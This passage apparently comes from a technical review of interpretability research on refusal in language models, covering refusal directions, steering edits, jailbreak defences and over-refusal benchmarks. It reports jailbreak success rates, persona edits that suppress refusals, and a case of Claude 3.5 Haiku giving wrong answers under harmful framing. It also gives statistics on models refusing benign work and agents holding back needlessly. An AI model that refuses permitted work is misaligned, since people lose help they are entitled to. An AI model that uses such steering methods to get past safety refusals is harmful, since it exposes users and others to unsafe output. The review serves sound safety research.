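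| Model | Method | Jailbreaks that succeed | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, CoCoNot | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 63.0% |
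| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 71.7% |

HARC blocked most jailbreaks without the large rise in over-refusal that ordinary fine-tuning caused. However, ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that preserves behaviour on harmless prompts, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the coupling.

The method was least effective against requests disguised as code, whose success rate fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues argue that training gets almost no signal when a hidden state is at right angles to both directions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the cosine between a hidden state and a direction is most sensitive to small changes in the hidden state when the two are at right angles. More likely, the model represents disguised requests so differently from plain ones that what it learns from the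 plain ones doesn't carry over.

The prompt-side refusal direction also still mixes harmfulness with refusal, since Chua and colleagues computed it from harmful and harmless prompts. The reply-side direction separates them better because it compares refusals with harmful replies, and the requests are harmful in both cases.

### Wrong answers in place of refusals

A harm signal can also change an answer without causing a refusal. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They reported this in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of early results from Anthropic's interpretability team.

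The model's accuracy was 48.1%, about what guessing would give. If it had consistently chosen the wrong answer to mislead the user, accuracy would have been close to zero. Yet its hidden states still contained the right answer. In about 93% of cases, a feature that marks correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one.

Goel and colleagues traced the errors to attention heads that normally carry the correct option forward. Two kinds of features reduced these heads' attention to the correct option. Some marked harmful phrases in the text. Another, the "refuse and redirect" feature, is usually active when the model declines a harmful request and suggests an alternative. Weakening this feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Making the wrong option look more harmful also raised accuracy, to 81%, as we would expect if the heads attend less to whichever option seems more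 harmful.

This differs from the open refusals that Cheng and colleagues studied, which hardly depended on changes in attention scores. The base model behind Claude 3.5 Haiku still got every question right after the harmful statements, so the behaviour appeared during later training. A researcher who only counted refusals would miss this behaviour. Edits that strengthen a harm signal could cause similar errors, so researchers should test them for answer accuracy as well as the number of refusals.

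### Personas can block a refusal

Even a strong refusal signal may not produce a refusal, because the outcome also depends on the character the model adopts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* tested this with 313 harmful prompts. The researchers artificially induced a compliant persona partway through the network, then tried to bring refusals back. The table shows how often the models refused:

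| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant persona | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona, with refusal direction added at an early layer | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona, with refusal direction added at one late layer | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona, with refusal direction added at two late layers | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Persona, with its direction removed at a later layer | 85.9% | 75.7% |
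| Persona, with a random direction removed at that layer | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Adding the refusal direction at late layers fully restored Qwen's refusals and partly restored Llama's, but adding it earlier didn't help. The paper concludes that the models still compute refusal under the persona, but the persona prevents the last layers from expressing it. The persona is unlikely to work by cancelling the refusal direction, because the persona and refusal directions were far from opposite, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen.

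The paper's best result, 96.8% refusals in Llama, is less informative than it looks because the researchers removed the persona direction at the layer where they had just added it, which mostly undoes their edit. The table shows the results of removing it at a later layer, which are better evidence. The artificial persona also damaged the text. In Llama, 56% of replies were incoherent, so many of the replies that didn't refuse harmful requests weren't useful answers to them either. A persona produced by a prompt might work differently.

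Refusal also depends on how the model represents the user. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* describes this representation in terms of the user's knowledge, intent, emotions and beliefs, each occupying a small set of directions in hidden-state space. A prompt's position along some of these directions predicts whether the model will refuse it. Taking the user into account could be appropriate, since a user's intent affects whether an answer would be harmful. But the same question can then start at different distances from the refusal region for different users, so a fixed editing strength won't suit them all.

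The right direction may also vary with context. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* found that, in Qwen3-1.7B, a refusal vector computed from prompts without extra instructions wasn't enough to restore refusals when such instructions were present.

### What an edit should target

Distinguishing the two failures helps in practice. Weng and colleagues built a system called Sentinel that computes one score for the harm signal and another for the refusal signal before the model replies. From these, it decides whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness, both or neither to the request. The table gives average results over eight models, on jailbreaks that had mostly succeeded before and harmless requests that the models had mostly refused:

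| Method | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96.0% | 88.7% |
| Safety reminder on every request | 30.5% | 85.2% |
| Sentinel, harm score only | 39.9% | 74.3% |
| Sentinel, refusal score only | 37.2% | 67.5% |
| Sentinel, both scores | 35.2% | 55.7% |

Sentinel adds text instead of editing hidden states, but an editing method could use the same two scores in its gate.

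When the model detects the harm and answers anyway, the edit should strengthen refusal. The harm signal can gate the edit, since it distinguishes these requests from ordinary ones. The refusal direction should be computed from harmful prompts alone, by subtracting the average activation for answered prompts from the average for refused ones. The persona results suggest applying the edit in late layers, or removing whatever blocks the refusal. Strengthening the harm signal makes less sense, because the model has already detected the harm, and Claude's wrong answers show that a harm signal doesn't always lead to an open refusal.

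A small trial supports moving these hidden states toward refusal. In a Dartmouth College thesis, Xu compared harmful requests that a model refused with ones it answered, using hidden states from the first eight tokens of the reply. An edit toward the refusal region blocked 11 of 14 harmful replies and preserved all 50 harmless ones. Xu's detector scored 0.96 out of 1 for ranking the two kinds of harmful request, but only 0.59 on a stricter measure that penalises false alarms. Ranking is also easier once the reply has begun, because the first few words often show whether it is a refusal.

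When the model doesn't recognise that a request is harmful, the edit has to supply information that the hidden states at the end of the prompt may not contain. A gate based on the harm signal won't open, and an edit without a gate would affect ordinary requests just as much. The missing information could come from a separate classifier or from training on similar disguised requests.

The harm signal often returns as the model writes, so a system could also check for it in the reply. The system could hold back the first 32 tokens and, if the signal in them is high, have the model start again with the refusal direction added. This would delay every reply slightly and work less well for requests disguised as code, where the signal stays weaker even during the reply.

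## Refusals from lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds

A model may refuse because it lacks knowledge ("I don't know") or on safety grounds ("I can't help with that"). If both refusals depend on the same direction in hidden-state space, a vector computed from harmful requests could also stop a model from making up facts. But an edit meant to reduce over-refusal on safety grounds might then make the model invent more answers.

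### Four matched prompts

A fair comparison needs prompts that differ in the reason for refusing and in little else. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, by Son, Kim and colleagues, uses prompts in sets of four. In one set, every prompt asks how to find a phone number:

| Prompt | Whose phone number | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based refusal | Zane Carter, a character in a novel | Refuse |
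| Knowledge control | The Library of Congress | Answer |
| Safety-based refusal | Sarah Johnson, a resident of the user's building | Refuse |
| Safety control | The building's management office | Answer |

Son and colleagues tested three chat models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B). They also tested a copy of each that they had trained further, first to decline questions beyond its knowledge and then to decline unsafe requests. They kept a set of prompts only if all six models refused and answered as expected, which left 213 of 269 sets.

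At each layer, they took the hidden states of the last prompt token and computed one direction for each kind of refusal:

d_K = average of (h of knowledge-based refusal − h of its control)

d_S = average of (h of safety-based refusal − h of its control)

The cosine between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, in layers between a quarter and halfway through the network. It was slightly higher in the original models than in their retrained copies, so the further training didn't create this overlap. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, had cosines of 0.78 and 0.72.

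In the example set, both controls replace a person with an institution, so both subtractions include the difference between people and institutions. If many sets do this, the cosine would be high even without a shared refusal mechanism. Son and colleagues checked that shared templates couldn't explain the similarity between the two kinds of refused prompt, but they compared whole hidden states, which wouldn't reveal a difference common to both subtractions. Controls that keep a person in the question, such as "my doctor" or "my senator", would test whether this difference raises the cosine.

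### Shared and specific parts

To separate what the two directions have in common, Son and colleagues first scaled each to length 1. Calling the results k and s, the shared direction lies halfway between them:

c = (k + s) / ‖k + s‖

shared part of k = (k · c) c

specific part of k = k − (k · c) c

The formulas for s are the same. Suppose k is (0.92, 0.39) and s is (0.92, −0.39), which gives a cosine of about 0.7. Then c is (1, 0), both shared parts are (0.92, 0), and the specific parts are (0, 0.39) for k and (0, −0.39) for s.

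In the six models, the shared parts had lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific parts 0.32 to 0.39, and Son and colleagues concluded that most of each direction is shared. But these lengths follow from the cosine between the two directions, so they aren't separate evidence. If the cosine is ρ, the shared part has length √((1 + ρ)/2) and the specific part √((1 − ρ)/2). Even two directions at right angles would have shared parts of length 0.71. The specific parts are exact opposites by construction, so moving a hidden state along the knowledge-specific part is the same as moving it backwards along the safety-specific part.

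### Probes that transfer in one direction

A stronger test is whether a probe trained on one kind of refusal recognises the other. Son and colleagues trained probes to distinguish refused prompts from their controls, with these results across the six models:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowledge | 0.95–0.96 |
| Safety | Safety | 0.82–0.86 |
| Safety | Knowledge | 0.80–0.86 |
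| Knowledge | Safety | 0.58–0.63 |

The safety probe did about as well on knowledge prompts as on new safety prompts, while the knowledge probe did little better than chance (0.5) on safety prompts. Son and colleagues infer that safety-based refusals rely more on the shared component, and that knowledge-based refusals also depend on a more specific signal.

A simpler explanation is that the probe may detect the invented names that often appear in knowledge prompts, without learning anything about refusal. That would explain both its high accuracy on knowledge prompts and its failure on safety prompts, where the names are ordinary. Accuracy also depends on both the probe's direction and its constant b, so a knowledge probe could rank safety prompts correctly and still put most of them on the same side of its boundary.

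### Committing to a refusal and giving a reason

Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and specifies the reason later. For their main evidence, they took the knowledge-specific part at the last layer and measured how far d_K and d_S extended along it at every layer. Both values stayed near zero through most of the network, then separated in the final layers, with d_K positive and d_S negative.

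The separation at the last layer is guaranteed because the specific parts are opposites, but it is informative that the separation appears so late. Son and colleagues repeated the measurement with reference directions from other layers and still found the separation concentrated near the end. Scale could explain part of this, because they did not normalize d_K and d_S, and such differences tend to grow as successive layers add to the residual stream.

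They also used the models' final matrix to find which words each direction makes more likely. In the retrained Llama, the shared direction favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between k and s separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". This is consistent with the model putting its reason for refusing into words at a late stage.

But something must trigger a refusal before the model commits to it. Weng and colleagues found that early layers already distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the gap between Son and colleagues' two transfer tests also appears in early layers. A fuller account would therefore have three steps: the model detects a problem, commits to refusing, and then states the reason.

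### Adding each direction

Son and colleagues added each direction to the three retrained models' activations on prompts the models normally answer. In Llama, each direction greatly increased refusals on both knowledge and safety controls. The increases were moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. Adding the knowledge-specific or safety-specific part of a direction could also change the reason a model gave for refusing. In a published example, adding the knowledge-specific part led the model to cite missing information, while adding the safety-specific part led it to cite safety.

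These experiments show that the directions can cause refusals, but not that they can make a model refuse prompts it wrongly answers. The researchers had removed every set in which any model answered a prompt it should have refused, and they tested the directions only on prompts that the models should answer. They didn't repeat the edits on the original models. Their software counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "unfortunately", which can also appear in a helpful answer.

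### Studies that find nearly separate directions

Other researchers have found much less overlap. In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan compared differences in means for harmful requests and for questions beyond the model's knowledge. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) computed each direction from 64 pairs of prompts. They made each pair by replacing the part of a prompt that determines whether the model should refuse. For example, they changed *Pride and Prejudice* to an invented novel, and a tutorial on picking a lock to a tutorial on drafting a meal plan.

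| Study | Model | Cosine between knowledge and safety directions |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 0.79 |
| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |
| Son and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 |
| Aaliyan | Gemma 2 9B | 0.12 |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 |

Differences in how the studies chose layers can't explain the gap for Llama, because Aaliyan's highest value at any layer is far below Son and colleagues' figure. The prompts are a likelier cause. Son and colleagues matched knowledge prompts to safety prompts, whereas Itai and colleagues matched each prompt only to its own control. Itai and colleagues' knowledge pairs are therefore trivia questions, while their safety pairs are instructions. Matching knowledge prompts to safety prompts can reveal a common direction that differences in topic would hide, but it can also create one, and the swap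 from people to institutions might do this.

Filtering also affects the cosine. Every refused prompt in the 213 sets led to a refusal in every model, so the hidden states just before the reply should all contain a decision to refuse. Qwen3-4B answered some of Itai and colleagues' questions about invented things, so their knowledge direction partly represents an unfamiliar name in a question the model answers. Recomputing the direction from only the questions the model declined would show how much this lowers the cosine.

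The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of only 0.19, but edits along one still affected the other kind of refusal. When Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, it replied that it didn't recall such a character. After they subtracted the safety direction, it named a made-up actress. Edits with random vectors had no consistent effect. Joad and colleagues likewise found that their 11 categories had distinct directions with similar effects on refusal.

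Aaliyan found no such spillover in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the safety direction cut safety-based refusals from 98% to 16%, while "don't know" replies rose from 82% to 88%, a change small enough to be chance. Both findings can hold because removing a direction sets a hidden state's component along it to zero, while subtracting a large multiple can make that component strongly negative. Knowledge-based refusals may not need the safety direction, but subtracting enough of it may still suppress them. Anyone who edits a model to reduce over-refusal should therefore also test it on questions it can't answer.

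### Known and unknown names

The signal that starts a knowledge-based refusal is clearest for unfamiliar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to "Yellow Submarine" and another to "Turquoise Submarine". In Gemma 2 2B, these features separated the two groups best from about layer 9 onwards, well before the final layers where Son and colleagues found the reason for a refusal forming.

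The features came from the base model, before chat training, but they also controlled refusals in the chat model. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name feature raised refusals in Gemma 2 2B to almost 100%. Adding the feature also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Preventing the model from writing to the feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

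Ferrando and colleagues used strengths of 400 to 550 with a direction of length 1, so the edit was about twice as long as the hidden state. Son and colleagues used strengths of at most 20, which may be why their edits had so little effect in Gemma.

Unknown names also change how the model looks up facts. Some attention heads carry information about a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names. In contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that vectors for safety-based refusals hardly depend on changes in attention scores. The two kinds of refusal may therefore begin differently, even if they share later steps. Ferrando and colleagues didn't measure how much of the rise in refusals depended on attention. Measuring that would require the same blocking experiment that Cheng and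 colleagues ran.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, features for the assistant's turn activate "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar names. The model can therefore give a false answer when it recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. In one case, it was asked for a paper by a researcher whose name it recognised, and it named one that other people had written.

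### Edits that make models abstain

Several groups have edited models to decline questions for reasons other than an unfamiliar name. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) asks models questions about a passage that may not contain the answer and tells them they can decline. Adding a direction for unanswerable questions at one token and one layer made models decline more often. When the direction was subtracted at the strongest setting, they declined only 19.4% of unanswerable questions in one test. The rate of declining rose or fell together for answerable and unanswerable questions, as expected from an edit without a gate.

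Steering can target a model's confidence instead. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B could either answer or abstain. Steering it from low to high confidence cut abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%. The paper defined confidence as the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the steering vector may partly encode the choice to abstain. *Dr. No* (2026) applies feature steering to models that answer questions about images, aiming to make them abstain when the evidence is inadequate.

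Models sometimes answer impossible questions even though their activations distinguish those questions from answerable ones. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) studied mathematics and programming questions that break a formal rule, such as asking for the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined. Across 11 models, a single direction in the activations separated impossible questions from answerable ones with an average score of 0.94. The score is the chance that a random impossible question ranks above a random answerable one, so guessing would score 0.5. But the models sometimes gave answers such as "0" for the cotangent, and they almost never used ordinary refusal phrases.

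Du and Hu argue that this signal does not reach the mechanism for safety-based refusals. Its average cosine with the safety direction was only 0.09 after they removed the main ways in which answerable questions vary. Without that step, the average was 0.24 and one value was as high as 0.78, so the signal and the safety direction are less separate than they appear from the 0.09 average.

Their edits show that the direction can affect replies. In Mistral-7B, adding it to the activations for answerable questions made the model treat them as invalid 33 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. Subtracting it for impossible questions that the model had flagged made the model answer 38 to 44 points more often than the random control did. The results were less consistent in three other models, partly because strong edits damaged their text. The direction also had weaker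 effects on questions about a passage, so it may not control "no answer" replies in general.

### False premises in role-play

None of these experiments involved role-playing models, so any conclusion about role-play is an inference. The first problem is that the model knows things the character doesn't. When a user asks Gandalf about Aunt Petunia, the model recognises her name, so a feature for unknown names should stay inactive, and features for known names may favour an answer. To refuse, the model has to notice that the question doesn't fit the character.

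A false premise can be even harder to notice. If someone asks a model playing Gandalf how he used invisibility spells to evade the Black Riders, every name is familiar and comes from his own story. The question combines them incorrectly, and the model has to recall the events of the story to detect the error.

The closest evidence comes from *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026), which tested whether five models' hidden states could distinguish real Reddit questions with false premises from sound ones. Difference-in-means directions scored 0.74 to 0.78 on the same kind of measure Du and Hu used. The models' confidence in their answers scored only 0.49 to 0.58, so they were about equally confident on both kinds of question. On another benchmark, hidden states scored 0.97 to 0.99 at detecting unanswerable questions, but a classifier given only the questions' text scored 0.87. Much of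 the near-perfect result could therefore come from wording.

With such a moderate signal, pushing a model to object more often also produces many false objections. When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of false premises but also to 57% of sound ones. Giving the instruction only when a hidden-state probe flagged the question lowered these rates to 42% and 14%.

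Adding a refusal vector to every question should face the same limit. If h₁ is the hidden state for a question with a false premise and h₂ the hidden state for an ordinary one, then after the edit

(h₁ + λd) − (h₂ + λd) = h₁ − h₂

The edit moves both questions closer to refusal without moving them further apart. Later layers might enlarge a small difference between them, but if the model hasn't represented the conflict, there is little difference to enlarge. A gate has the same problem, which would explain why the benefit of Liu and colleagues' edit was least clear on conflicts with the model's own knowledge.

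Researchers could test this inference by first asking the model questions out of character, such as whether Gandalf used invisibility spells against the Black Riders, and sorting them by whether it answers correctly. They could then ask the original questions in character and add the same refusal vector each time. If the inference is right, the edit should correct more replies in the group the model answered correctly out of character, at the same level of over-refusal. They should also train a probe on the in-character hidden states to check that the knowledge is active there. If the model lacks the fact, the prompt or further training would have to supply it.

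## Harmless requests that are refused by mistake

Most of the edits described so far make a model more likely to refuse. Correcting over-refusal means making it less likely to refuse, but only on requests it should answer. These can be hard to identify because the model already responds to them as if they were harmful.

### Two kinds of borderline request

Many over-refusals are responses to harmless requests with alarming wording. "How do I kill a Python process?" is about closing a program, but it uses the same verb as questions about murder. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, asked Llama-2-7B-chat how to kill the lights in a room, and it declined to give instructions for violent activities.

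Other requests are harmful but mildly worded. Wang, Hu and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who wants a browser extension that reads customers' Amazon profiles and sets prices by gender, apparent income and ethnicity. This reads like an ordinary programming request, but the extension would discriminate against customers. An edit that makes a model less cautious in general may lead it to write the extension as well as answer the question about the lights.

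### How XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some involve violence in a safe setting, such as building a weapon in Minecraft, and others ask for private details about fictional characters. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these prompts, so *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly changing the safe ones, such as one about killing a person instead of a Python process.

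Röttger and colleagues read the models' replies to safe prompts themselves and counted partial refusals separately. A reply that calls killing time at an airport unsafe and then suggests ways to do it is a partial refusal. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 22%. Without the system prompt, the rates fell to 14% and 16%. GPT-4 fully refused 6% and partially refused 2%. They attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react too strongly to particular words.

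XSTest is small, and newer models soon did well on it. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore automated the writing of test prompts. It used Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, to write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrite each as five harmless ones. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe, which left 80,000. A harder subset of about 1,000 contains prompts that several leading models refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts identifies models that answer everything.

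Some of the "over-refusals" in the hard subset may be correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote are harmful. That would be up to about 1,400 of the 80,000, which is more than the whole hard subset, and models are especially likely to refuse harmful prompts. The selection also exaggerates the refusal rates of the models used to help choose its prompts.

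Some labels are debatable too. Cui and colleagues count it as over-refusal if a model won't tell a shop owner which shoplifting methods to look out for, but a shoplifter could send the same request.

Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts nearly always refused more harmless ones too (rank correlation 0.89). On the hard subset of harmless prompts, Claude 3 Opus refused 91%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%, Llama-3.1-8B 31% and GPT-4o 7%.

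### Current models

Recent models do well on XSTest. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores between 0.95 and 0.99 for six models, including GPT-5 (0.97) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.96). The scores come from Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), which combines the safe and unsafe prompts, so they don't measure over-refusal alone. If every lost point came from a safe prompt, a score of 0.96 would mean an over-refusal rate of about 7%. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, marks the test as saturated. Public results for OR-Bench are older. Stanford AIMS's *OR-Bench* page covers 26 models, none newer than 2024.

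Over-refusal is still common in specialist work. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of benign biology research prompts, though there were only 12, each asked five times. DeepSeek R1 refused none of the prompts, benign or otherwise. Framing greatly changed how often some models refused. Amazon Nova Pro's overall refusal rate rose from under 1% to 87% under one alternative framing.

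*SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether AI agents proceed with an action or hold back. Models held back in 28% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in only 1% of the cases where they should have held back. The benchmark contains many cases designed to provoke unnecessary caution, so the 28% figure is probably higher than the rate in everyday use.

Models also refuse requests in tests that have little to do with safety. *GlobeBench* (2026) measures how well models simulate environments in text. Claude Opus 5 refused 64% of its items and Claude Fable 5 refused 80%, while the newer Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused about 41% between them. None of the 16 models from outside the Claude family refused any. The refusals came with a content-filter code. If a separate filter made the decision, editing the model's hidden states wouldn't change it.

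### Where mistaken refusals lie

A single vector can correct over-refusals only if they share a feature that needed refusals lack. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, a study from March 2026, looked for such a feature in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers placed harmless, alarming and harmful texts in templates for five tasks: translation, sentiment analysis, rephrasing, decryption and answering questions from a passage. For example, they counted a refusal to translate a question about making chlorine gas as a mistake, because translation is a harmless task.

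The experiment produced 48 mistaken refusals, 75 needed refusals and 157 answers to harmless requests. For each kind of refusal, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of the answered requests from the average hidden state of the refused ones.

In the middle layers, the hidden states formed clusters by task. Harmless requests that the model refused lay inside the cluster for their task, among the requests that it answered. At layer 12, the silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are tight and far apart, was 0.45 for the tasks. It never exceeded 0.17 for refused and answered requests within a task.

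The researchers then extended the study to twelve tasks, 3,725 prompts and two more models. They computed a separate refusal direction for each task and measured how much of the resulting set one direction could capture:

| Model | Needed refusals | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

Refusals of harmful requests have a fairly consistent direction in all three models. The direction of mistaken refusals varies much more by task in Llama, but only slightly more in the other two models.

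In the original Llama experiment, the directions for needed and mistaken refusals had a cosine of 0.41 at layer 17. Moving a hidden state one unit back along the needed-refusal direction therefore moves it only 0.41 units back along the mistaken-refusal direction. A global edit of this kind should weaken correct refusals more than mistaken ones, and it did:

| Edit | Mistaken refusals | Needed refusals |
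|---|---|---|
| Removing the global refusal direction | 55% → 25% | 65% → 20% |
| Task-specific edit | 55% → 0% | 65% → 30% |

The task-specific edit eliminated the mistaken refusals but also removed more than half of the needed ones. It requires the system to know which task the user has requested.

The geometric evidence is weaker than it looks in the cluster plots. Prompts for the same task share a template, so we would expect them to cluster whether or not the model refuses them. A refused request can be close to answered ones and still differ from them along a direction that later layers use. All 48 mistaken refusals in the original experiment came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis, which are too few to show how much the direction varies. The labels are also puzzling, because the study treats both tasks as harmless but lists 66 of the 75 needed refusals under them.

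Still, the results are evidence against using one global refusal vector to fix over-refusal. They don't show whether a vector computed from the harmless requests that the model refused would work.

### Removing only the false-refusal part

Wang, Hu and colleagues compute such a vector. They use 128 harmful requests, 128 ordinary harmless ones and 128 "pseudo-harmful" ones, which are harmless requests from OR-Bench's hard subset that the model leans toward refusing. At a given layer and token, the true-refusal vector v is the difference in means between harmful and ordinary harmless requests, scaled to length 1. The false-refusal vector w is the difference in means between pseudo-harmful and ordinary harmless requests. The two overlap, so the method subtracts some or all of the overlap from w:

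w′ = w − β(v · w)v

The number β, which the paper calls λ, sets how much of the overlap to subtract. With β = 1, w′ is at right angles to v. The researchers then scale w′ to length 1, call it u, and remove each hidden state's component along it:

h ← h − (u · h)u

The edit is applied at every layer and token. Unlike adding a fixed vector, it changes a hidden state in proportion to how far the state already points along the direction u. It can also be built into the model's weights in advance, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

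For a small example, suppose that a hidden state has two numbers, one for alarming wording and one for what harmful requests have in common. The model refuses when they add up to more than 4. The averages are (0, 0) for harmless requests, (0, 6) for harmful ones and (4, 3) for pseudo-harmful ones. Then v = (0, 1), w = (4, 3) and v · w = 3. With β = 1, w′ = (4, 3) − 3 × (0, 1) = (4, 0), and the edit sets the first number to zero. The table gives the sum of the two numbers after different edits, including for an ambiguous request at (3, 4.5):

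| Edit | Harmful (0, 6) | Pseudo-harmful (4, 3) | Ambiguous (3, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| β = 1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| β = 0.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| β = 0.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| β = 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

With β = 1, the model answers the pseudo-harmful request and still refuses the harmful one. With β = 0.8, it also answers the ambiguous request. With β = 0.6, it starts answering the harmful request, because w′ now contains too much of v.

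Llama-2-7B-chat behaved similarly. When Wang, Hu and colleagues removed w without subtracting the overlap, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 2% to 46%. When they subtracted the overlap, the share was 3%. At β = 1 the model refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, at 0.8 it agreed but objected to the practice, and at 0.6 it gave instructions. Lowering β to 0.6 is dangerous, however, because the model then also outlined the extension for discriminatory pricing, which it had refused to do at β = 1.

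The main results use β = 1. The table gives the percentage of requests answered before and after the edit. The XSTest column covers 66 safe prompts that Llama-2-7B-chat was especially likely to refuse. OKTest is another set of safe questions containing alarming words.

| Model | Harmful | OR-Bench hard subset | XSTest, hard safe prompts | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3.2 → 2.3 | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 61 → 66 |
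| Llama 3 8B | 3.1 → 6.1 | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 96 → 95 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.6 → 5.4 | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 59 → 65 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.6 → 2.3 | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 67 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.3 → 0.8 | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 67 → 66 |

The edit reduced over-refusal in every model and let through few extra harmful requests. The gains were largest on OR-Bench, which supplied the prompts for the vector, and close to zero on OKTest in three models. This fits the idea that mistaken refusals don't all share one direction. Llama 2 7B's XSTest result is 42.4% in one of the paper's tables and 57.6% in another. These add up to 100%, so one may be a refusal rate.

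The method also needs v and w to be reasonably distinct. In the larger version of the March 2026 study, the directions for needed and mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B. Subtracting the overlap would leave 74% of the mistaken-refusal direction's length in Llama, but only 44% in Gemma.

Sheng and colleagues later criticised the method for disturbing ordinary prompts. Their plots showed that the edit moved the hidden states of harmless prompts a long way. The share of safe XSTest prompts answered fell from 92% to 62% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 72% in Qwen2.5-7B, though it rose from 82% to 88% in Gemma 2 9B. But Sheng and colleagues added the calibrated vector to make models refuse jailbreaks, whereas Wang, Hu and colleagues designed the method to remove false refusals. The criticism therefore applies less to the original edit, which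 changed scores on general knowledge tests by about a point or less.

### Choosing which way to push

Wang, Hu and colleagues apply the same operation to every request. Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024), in *SCANS*, instead decide for each request whether to push the model toward refusal or away from it. Their refusal direction d is a difference in means, computed from 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions.

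The hidden state at the end of a request is a poor basis for this decision because it may already contain the mistaken refusal. Cao and colleagues therefore append the word "Sure" to the request, as if the model had begun to comply. They then subtract the hidden state at the end of "Sure" from the one at the end of the request. The difference should reflect the start of a helpful answer if the request is harmless, and the start of a harmful answer if it is harmful.

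They average this change over known harmful requests to get a reference direction. For a new request, they compute the cosine between its own change and the reference at each of a range of layers, and average the cosines to get a score s. The edit is

if s < T, then h ← h − λd

if s ≥ T, then h ← h + λd

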